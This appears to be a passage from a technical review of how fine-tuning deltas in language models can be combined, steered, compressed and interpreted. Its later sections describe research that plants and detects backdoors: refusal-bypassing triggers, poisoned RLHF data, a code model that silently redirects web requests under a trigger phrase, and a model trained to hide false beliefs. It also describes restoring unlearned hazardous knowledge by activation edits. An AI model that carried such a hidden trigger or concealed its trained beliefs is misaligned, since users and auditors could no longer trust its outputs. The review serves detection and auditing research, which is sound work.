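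Deltas combine cleanly only if each one leaves the other tasks alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues named this condition weight disentanglement in 2023. For every text $x$ that belongs to task $t$, it requires

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_s\alpha_s\tau_s\Big) = f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t).$$

Linearity doesn't guarantee that task vectors can be added without interference. Suppose a model has two weights, and the derivatives of its output with respect to them are $(1,0)$ on task 1's texts and $(0.5,1)$ on task 2's. The task vectors are $\tau_1=(1,0)$ and $\tau_2=(0,1)$. Adding both changes the output by 1 on task 1, as intended, but by 1.5 on task 2, because $\tau_1$ adds 0.5 to the change of 1 from $\tau_2$. The vector $(1,-0.5)$ would have the same effect as $\tau_1$ on task 1 and no effect on task 2.

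Porrello and colleagues train for vectors of the harmless kind by penalising $\alpha^2\,\tau^\top G\,\tau$, the formula introduced earlier for the average squared change in the output, with $G$ computed on the *other* tasks' texts. In the example, the penalty at $\alpha=1$ is 0.25 for $(1,0)$ and zero for $(1,-0.5)$. The full $G$ has a row and a column for every weight in the model, so they approximate it with two small matrices per layer. One summarises the activations that enter the layer, and the other summarises the gradients at its output. Different teams can share these matrices without sharing their data.

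They report state-of-the-art results for adding and subtracting task vectors, and less need to tune $\alpha$. However, the derivation assumes a linearised network, and their tests include eight image-classification tasks on CLIP, a model of images and text, which are very different from chat preferences. A low loss along the line between two deltas, as between the SFT runs described earlier, also doesn't show that the deltas don't affect each other's tasks.

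A delta can also be added to a different base model. *ParamΔ for Direct Mixing* subtracts a base model's weights from those of its post-trained version and adds the difference to an updated base model, without any training. It reports a gap of less than 2% relative to ordinary post-training. By the first-order formula, the transplanted delta changes the new model's logits by $J'(x)\,\Delta\theta$, where $J'$ is the Jacobian of the new base model. The transplant should therefore work to the extent that $J'$ agrees with the original base model's Jacobian. An updated version of the same model can meet this condition, but a separately pretrained model probably can't. Even renumbering one model's neurons, which doesn't change its function, would apply each part of the delta to the wrong neuron.

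### Two fine-tunes with opposite aims

An ordinary delta contains much that has nothing to do with the behaviour of interest, such as the format of the training answers. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tries to cancel this by fine-tuning twice. For sycophancy, the researchers collected answers to simple questions from the model under a system prompt that asked for the trait, and again under one that asked for its opposite. They then trained one copy of the model on each set, using LoRA and leaving out the system prompts. The steering direction is

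$$w = \theta^+ - \theta^- = \Delta\theta^+ - \Delta\theta^-,$$

and the steered model has the weights $\theta_0+\alpha w$. If the two deltas were $s+b$ and $s-b$, with $s$ for everything they share and $b$ for the behaviour, the difference would be exactly $2b$. In practice, chance differences between the runs remain. These can be large, as the earlier comparison of LoRA runs with different seeds showed.

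Weight steering was compared with persona vectors, a form of activation steering. A persona vector is the average activation on answers with a trait minus the average on answers without it, and it is added to the residual stream while the model runs. On sycophancy questions far from the training data, activation steering had little effect. Weight steering controlled the behaviour better before it harmed general abilities, and it changed the content of the answers as well as their tone.

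The researchers also tested a toy task, finding greatest common divisors. During fine-tuning, the user always suggested the right answer, so the model could answer correctly by agreeing instead of calculating. At test time, the user's suggestion was always wrong, and weight steering was again better than activation steering at counteracting the habit of agreeing. When the researchers steered models towards malicious behaviour, activation steering carried over less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically. If the model reasoned in writing first, activation steering also led to more final answers that didn't fit the reasoning.

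In the most practical test, researchers fine-tuned a model never to refuse school mathematics problems, then gave it harmful requests phrased like such problems. Adding a weight direction for refusal, obtained only from egregiously harmful questions, made the model refuse these requests, but activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalised surprisingly far, so someone who controls the training run may gain little from weight steering.

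These comparisons involve only one kind of activation steering, and the study checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. Both fine-tunes were supervised, so the study supports the idea that a contrast between SFT deltas can isolate a behaviour, but doesn't show whether a DPO delta, which already comes from contrasting pairs, can do so too.

### Changing most of the entries

The edits so far keep the pattern of the delta, but Yu and colleagues showed in 2023 that most of it can be removed with little loss of performance. They set 90% or even 99% of an SFT delta's entries to zero at random and multiplied the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share dropped.

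With this factor, each entry keeps its value on average, and so does the layer's extra output $\Delta W h$. The edit only adds noise. Consider one output of a layer with 4,096 inputs, and suppose that the products $\Delta W_{ij}h_j$ all have the same size. If they also have the same sign, the noise relative to the original effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\times 4096}},$$

or 4.7% for $p=0.9$ and 16% for $p=0.99$. If the signs are random, the noise for $p=0.9$ is about three times as large as the effect. So the edit should preserve a change that comes from many small contributions in the same direction, and swamp one that doesn't.

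By the same arithmetic, the delta can still work when some entries have the wrong sign. Reversing a random 10% of them shrinks the average effect to 80%. Dividing all the entries by 0.8 restores it, with noise of 1.2% in the aligned case. The exact magnitudes also matter little. In 2024, Liu and colleagues kept only the sign of each entry and one shared magnitude per matrix, and the compressed chat models performed nearly as well as the originals. For normally distributed entries, the simplified delta has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the full one.

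A second-order expansion explains why errors of this kind hardly raise the loss. Near the end of training, the gradient is close to zero, so an error $\epsilon$ in the fine-tuned weights costs about

$$L(\theta'+\epsilon)-L(\theta') \approx \tfrac12\,\epsilon^\top H\,\epsilon,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss and measures its curvature. Suppose a model has a million weights, and its loss has a curvature of 1 along 100 directions and is flat along all others. An error of length 1 along one of the curved directions raises the loss by 0.5. A random error of the same length raises it by about 0.00005, because nearly all of it lies in flat directions.

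The change in the function therefore depends on the combined effect of the delta's entries on the activations that real texts produce. Many different sets of entries have nearly the same effect.

This tolerance has limits. In the earlier noise experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a random delta of the same length as the real one ruined the model's ability to do mathematics. Dropping 90% of a delta's entries adds noise about three times as long as the delta, so it can be harmless only if the delta is small. Likewise, Yu and colleagues found that their method worked on SFT deltas with entries within about 0.002 but failed on deltas from continued pretraining, where the entries reached about 0.03. DPO deltas are often much shorter than SFT deltas, which should make them more tolerant of noise, but a deliberately chosen error could still do great harm.

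### One trained vector per layer

If only the combined effect matters, something far simpler than a delta might reproduce it. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, tested this for RLVR. They froze the starting model and added a trained vector to the output of each chosen layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + d_\ell.$$

The vector $d_\ell$ is the same for every text and every token position. The smallest model tested has 1.5 billion weights and 28 layers, so one vector per layer would come to about 43,000 numbers. The vectors were trained to make the frozen model imitate a version of itself tuned with GRPO or DAPO.

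On most tasks, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The experiments covered mathematics, science, code and instruction following in five models with up to 14 billion weights.

A single vector worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. A possible reason is that a fixed vector $d$ added after the last layer changes the logit of token $w$ by the same amount, $u_w\cdot d$, at every position (ignoring layer normalisation), so it can't make "wait" more likely only after a mistake. If the vector enters earlier, the remaining layers can turn it into different effects in different contexts. Cai and colleagues therefore let the strength of the vector vary with the activation at each position. This improved results at all four late layers they tested, while a fixed version with the same number of trained parameters did not.

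The vectors were also much worse at imitating models that hadn't come from reinforcement learning, and some of those runs collapsed. When the gap between the starting model and the one it imitated was larger, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors. RLVR seems easy to compress partly because it leaves the model close to where it started. Brief DPO does too, but these results don't show that a few vectors could replace a DPO delta.

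A vector's success is also weak evidence about how the original delta works. Cai and colleagues trained seven more sets of vectors, each at right angles to all the earlier ones at every layer. The 1.5B model's accuracy on a science benchmark was 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. Since very different vectors have similar effects, the delta need not act through any particular one.

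Training the vectors probably matters a great deal. Persona vectors are computed from average activations, and so is the direction whose removal hardly undid DPO's detoxification in Gemma 2B. Both had weak effects, which shows that an average is a poor substitute for a delta in those cases, but a vector trained at the same layer might do better.

### A language model edits the weights

A rank-one weight change adds a single direction by an amount that depends on the text, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount everywhere. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a useful rank-one edit without computing any gradients.

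In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics, but didn't allow it to write a training loop. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The edit fixed the model's tendency to get stuck in loops while reasoning. Before the edit, 93% of answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, mostly because the model kept repeating the same few lines. The other 7% finished, and about the same share of all answers were correct. The developers warn of these loops in their description of the model.

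Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the edit step by step from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran the model on them and subtracted the average residual stream on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones. Scaled to length 1, this gave a loop direction $u$. It then changed the output directions $v_i$ of MLP neurons in layers 15 and 19:

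$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \alpha\,(u\cdot v_i)\,u.$$

At $\alpha=1$, the neuron no longer writes anything along $u$. At $\alpha=6$, it writes five times as much as before in the opposite direction, away from looping. For the whole matrix, the delta is

$$\Delta W = u\,s^\top, \qquad s_i = -\alpha\,(u\cdot v_i),$$

with $s_i=0$ for neurons left alone. This has the same outer-product form as a gradient step at one position. If $a$ is the list of neuron activations, the edit adds $(s\cdot a)\,u$ to the residual stream.

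Astra chose the neurons and $\alpha$ by trial and error on practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, random direction | 12.5% |
| All neurons, $\alpha=1$ | 33% |
| All neurons, $\alpha=2$ | 43% |
| All neurons, $\alpha=3$ | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, $\alpha=6$ | 55% |

The random direction had little effect, so the choice of $u$ matters. The final edit covers 64 neurons in each of the two layers, and each neuron's output direction has 1,024 entries, for a total of 131,072 weights. Barry counted 130,188 that had changed. The rest probably rounded back to their old values.

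After the edit, 33% of the answers to MATH-500 still reached the token limit. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had worked only on mathematics. The rise would make sense if loops had been spoiling the IFEval answers too.

The edit didn't teach the model any mathematics, so in the earlier dispute about new abilities it is a clear case of elicitation. In a second test, Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Switching off Qwen's long "thinking" mode is an easier way to avoid the fault. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with that mode off, a range that includes the edited model's 48.1%.

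Barry also found that most of Astra's search was unnecessary. It took 15 minutes to find $u$ and about eight hours to settle on $s$, which one can get from a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. He labelled tokens in the model's own reasoning as looping or productive, recorded the neuron activations $a_t$ at each, and looked for the smallest $s$ that pushes only the looping ones:

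$$\min_s \sum_i |s_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad s\cdot a_t \le -m \ \text{(looping)}, \qquad |s\cdot a_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{(productive)}.$$

Here $m$ is the minimum push away from looping and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum disturbance allowed elsewhere. No $s$ satisfies every constraint, so the program allows violations but penalises them. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of $s$ to exactly zero. Barry then kept the eight most important neurons in each layer. In a second version, he replaced Astra's $u$ with a direction from a simple repetition detector, so the search involved no language model.

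| | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

An edit that changes an eighth as many weights thus does about as well. As with the random deletions, the particular entries matter much less than their combined effect.

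The experiment is weaker evidence that Astra can read weights than the title of the work suggests. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. It worked directly from the raw numbers only in separate experiments, on networks with at most 172,000 weights. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Astra made one attempt for each budget, and that with 25 runs of the model instead of 50, it raised the MATH-500 score only to 14.1%. Another attempt with the full budget might have found a better edit or a much worse one.

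## Reading the behavioural change from the delta

The edits to Qwen started from a known fault and required finding a delta that would fix it. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model has the reverse problem. They can often get the delta by subtracting the base model's weights, but they want to work out how the model's behaviour has changed, usually without the training data.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as answering any plain-language question about the difference between two models. Researchers can easily make test cases by choosing an answer and then fine-tuning a model until that answer is true. Most of the test models were therefore trained to do a single odd thing. Many contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Ordinary testing usually misses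 a backdoor unless a tester happens to type the trigger, but the weights that produce the behaviour are always present.

### The strongest directions of the delta

The singular value decomposition of a weight matrix's delta ranks its output directions $u_i$ by their singular values $\sigma_i$. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) treat the $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ as signs of new behaviour. Their motivation is an idealised case in which training fits a single input. Every gradient step is then an outer product with the same activation, so the whole delta has rank one and $u_1$ is the direction in which training pushed the layer's output.

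The method takes the top 20 directions from the attention output matrix and from the MLP output matrix in each layer. While the model processes ordinary chats, the method records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction. It flags a later text if any token falls outside a recorded range. Among $n$ texts of the same kind, the newest has a $1/n$ chance of having the lowest similarity to a given direction and the same chance of having the highest. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 texts, this bound is about 5%. The measured rates on ordinary chats were below 1% for the backdoored models.

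These models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. In their summary, Zhong and Raghunathan say their method flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered completions, but it flagged only 67% in one of the nine setups, a LoRA model with several triggers. They attribute the lower figure to trigger words such as "2024" that also occur in ordinary chats. With unusual trigger words, the figure rose only to 70%, although the method flagged about twice as many prompts before the model began to answer.

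Five of the models got their backdoors from poisoned data in RLHF with PPO, so they are closer to preference-tuned models. The method flagged 99.8% of their triggered completions. A simpler check, based on how far the activations had moved from the original model's, caught between 12% and 97%, depending on the model. So the strong directions of an RLHF delta can reflect a planted behaviour. However, the method doesn't show what that behaviour is, and it detects it only once somebody uses the trigger.

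The directions also affect what a model does. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a model trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. Editing its activations along directions from the delta restored 77% of its original score on the relevant benchmark.

They ran a million chat transcripts through the public instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to describe a change that nobody had planted. For each direction, GPT-5.1 read the ten transcripts with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest, then wrote a label of at most ten words. They then searched the labels for keywords and tested some of the behaviours the labels described.

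| | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with "emoji" | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Replies with an emoji, on 50 suitable prompts | 26% | 50% | 6% |
| Labels with "step" | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Answers with the word "first", on 30 competition problems | 30% | 77% | 70% |

The labels correctly identify Qwen as the model that uses emojis most, a tendency the authors believe nobody had documented before. They don't rank the other two models correctly, since OLMo used emojis four times as often as Llama.

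OLMo's public training data allow a second check. Mathematics made up about 5% of a sample of its SFT data and 8% of a sample of its DPO data, but appeared in only 1.5% of the labels. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the data and appeared in none of the labels. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data on a subject needn't change behaviour. This is plausible, because examples that a model already predicts well produce a small error signal. But if so, a missing label is weak evidence against the method.

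About half of the labels for OLMo and Llama contained "multilingual", a word that may describe the transcripts better than the fine-tuning. Labelling random directions the same way would show how much of the list comes from the transcripts or from pretraining.

### One page about a weight change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a language model can describe a hidden change without anyone running the tuned model on text. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, the trigger was a project name such as "the Beech trial". When a task contained that name and asked for a request to billing.northwind.test, the model wrote code that sent the request to billing.northwind.invalid instead.

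A script turns the weight delta into two tables that fit on one page. For the first, it takes the strongest directions of the delta in the matrices that write to the residual stream and scores them against the vocabulary. In three models that Bulut examined while designing the page, the top 16 directions held only 15% to 19% of the squared length of a typical MLP output delta.

The second table therefore uses the whole change to one component, the MLP in the last layer. The answers to six example tasks contain 115 different tokens. For each token $t$, the script feeds the token's embedding $e_t$ to the MLP before and after fine-tuning, and computes

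$$d_t = \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(e_t) - \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(e_t).$$

It scores $d_t$ against the vocabulary and lists the five tokens that the change raises most. The embedding is a reasonable substitute for a real activation because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. When the model is about to write "test", its residual stream points towards the unembedding row of "test", which is also $e_{\text{test}}$.

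On one backdoored model's page, the top token in the row for "test" is "invalid", at nine standard deviations above the average token. The top token for a random direction typically reaches about 4.7. The other four tokens in the row are variants of the same word, such as "Invalid". None of 22 harmless fine-tunes raised "invalid" at that point. Every host name in the example tasks ends in "test", so a reader can infer that the tuned model replaces .test with .invalid. The page can't show the trigger, because the script processes one token at a time and detects only the effect.

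GPT-6 Astra read the page with the example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was meant to change. For this model, it gave a 93% probability that the fine-tuning had done something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover. When the brief permitted the new host, the probability fell to 5%. Bulut flagged a model if the probability was above 50%.

| Fine-tuned models | Flagged |
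|---|---|
| Host changed to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Host changed to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Host changed to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Host changed to .invalid, trained with LoRA | 0 of 48 |
| No hidden rule | 7 of 320 |

Astra also described the change correctly in all 40 cases in the first row. It flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change, but flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows.

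The method works best when one whole token replaces another at a place the page covers, which is the kind of change it was designed for. It failed on the LoRA adapters because they changed only the attention matrices, which left the last MLP unchanged and the second table empty. Most of the method's success also comes from the page, since a short script that looked for new words in host names did about as well as Astra, with no statistically significant difference.

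Running the model worked at least as well. Bulut gave the base and tuned models the six example tasks with their answers, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely in the tuned model. From this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. The backdoor had a slight effect even without its trigger, as expected from the update rule for such similar prompts.

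Another control used harmless models trained on tasks that openly asked for .invalid hosts. Their training answers contained "invalid" as often as a backdoored model's did, but only 2 of their 736 pages listed it. The base model already wrote such hosts when asked, so the harmless models had little to learn. As with OLMo's mathematics, a subject can appear in the training data without leaving a visible trace in the delta.

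### Traces in the activations

Narrow fine-tuning can show up even on text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

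$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average over texts of } \big(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\big).$$

The researchers read this vector in two ways. With Patchscope, they insert the vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word, then check which words the model predicts. They also add a multiple of the vector to the tuned model's activations while it generates text. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the predicted words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

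The tests covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Developers had trained some on documents containing false facts, some on harmful advice, some on number sequences that pass on a liking for cats, and others to hide a secret word in a guessing game. For each model, GPT-5 received the activation results, could send five prompts to the base and tuned models, and had to describe the subject of the training. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5 identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models and earned a 4 or 5, which requires specific details, for 30%. When it had 50 prompts but no activation results, these figures were 39% and 1%.

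Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always representing something like "baking", whatever the context. Nothing in the data penalises this, so it persists on unrelated text.

To test the explanation, they replaced the part of the tuned activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the corresponding part of the base model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the constant shift helped with the training task. On ordinary web text, the replacement lowered the loss for Qwen and Llama, as expected if the shift is overfitting. It raised the loss slightly for Gemma, but replacing other directions in Gemma was disruptive too.

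Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the trace. One web text for every ten documents weakened it greatly, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably name the subject. The models could still learn the false facts, though often less well, especially Llama. The readable traces are therefore partly a product of how researchers build test models, and they are likely to be much weaker in models trained on varied data.

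### Differences in the logits

A comparison of outputs needs no access to the inside of either model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute the change in each token's logit after a piece of text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

This equals the token's log-ratio plus an amount that is the same for every token at that position, so sorting tokens by $\Delta^v$ gives the same order as sorting by log-ratio. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, the model will still almost never write it there, but "cake" may be near the top of the list.

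One such list is noisy, so the method collects many. By default, it takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, records the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, and counts how often each token appears in these lists. A second version uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of increases with a few groups of tokens that tend to rise together. When Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained mostly coding words, and a third contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

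On a Qwen model trained on the baking documents, the simple count found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio, even with twice as much web text as baking text. GPT-5 also identified the subject better from the tokens from the count.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The token list included words related to about a third of the 52 beliefs, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief. Colour words appeared with Spanish or multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

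The matches are easier to see when you already have the list of beliefs. "Chocolate" gives an auditor a subject to investigate, but not the belief about it. Some matches also appeared no more often than common function words. "Copper" and "poetry" appeared at about 7% of positions, as did "for", "in" and "to".

The same method picked out "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay" for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. This fine-tune is broader than most in this field, although it was supervised and its style is very distinctive.

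### A tuned model that describes its own change

Goel and colleagues train a LoRA adapter that makes a tuned model report what its fine-tuning changed. They first made 4,660 small deltas $\Delta\theta_i$ from the same starting model $\theta_0$. Each one made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They then trained one adapter, $\Delta\theta_A$, to work with all of them:

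$$\min_{\Delta\theta_A}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big(\theta_0+\Delta\theta_i+\Delta\theta_A;\ q,\ y_i\big).$$

The question $q$ was always "What topic were you trained on?", and $y_i$ was the correct topic for delta $i$. The adapter and the question are the same for every delta, so the adapter can get a lower loss than a good guess only if the answer depends on $\Delta\theta_i$.

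A language model graded the answers for 100 new deltas on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3 4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter. The tuned model scored 1.21 when asked the same question without the adapter, and inferring the topic from its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as a tester who put the secret code before each of the 20 questions. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. The adapter was trained only on rank-1 deltas, but it also worked on deltas of higher rank. On deltas from full fine-tuning, it stayed accurate for Gemma3 4B but got clearly worse for Qwen3 4B.

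In a second test, each delta came from fine-tuning on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and a new adapter had to recover the headline. The adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen and 4.56 for Gemma.

Neither adapter transferred to the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines in Qwen, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as asking without an adapter. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets might help, but each training example requires a separate fine-tuned model.

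They also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but these got none of the 100 codes right in any of the five models tested. This is probably because reporting a topic only requires the adapter to trigger some version of the hidden behaviour, while reporting the code requires working backwards from a detector to the input it accepts. If so, the adapter may be responding to what the delta does to the model's activations while the model answers. The researchers leave open whether the adapter interprets weights or activations.

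### Does any of this work for broad preference tuning?

Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods can reliably describe a broad preference-tuning delta. The poisoned PPO models did come from RLHF, but they were used to test whether the method could detect a planted trigger, not whether it could identify what else RLHF had changed. The labels for OLMo, Qwen and Llama concern broad fine-tuning, and the emoji result is a success, but each of those deltas combines all the stages of post-training. In OLMo 2 1B, the SFT delta was about twenty times as long as the DPO delta, so the strongest directions of a combined delta probably come mostly from SFT.

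Minder and colleagues tried their activation method on ordinary chat tuning, using the base and chat versions of three small Qwen and Llama models, and found no clear trace of the tuning. The one apparent exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases in Qwen3 1.7B, such as "on this basis", whose significance they couldn't establish. They didn't have the real training data, so the grader judged relevance from a general description of chat tuning and may have missed something. Still, their explanation predicts this result, because varied data give the model no single subject to represent all the time.

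The effects of preference tuning may be even harder to read from the delta, because a preference for sounder reasoning, unlike one against swearing, involves few specific words that would show up in a token list. Altaf's swapped-label run also showed that a strong direction in a DPO delta doesn't necessarily reflect a preference.

The logit comparison seems the most promising method to try next. It would rank next tokens by their implicit reward when applied to a DPO model and its reference model. Olmo 3's public SFT and DPO checkpoints would allow a fair test. Researchers would use a method to predict specific differences in behaviour between the two checkpoints, then check the predictions on new prompts. They would then repeat the test on a model trained with swapped labels, where a good method should find no consistent preference.
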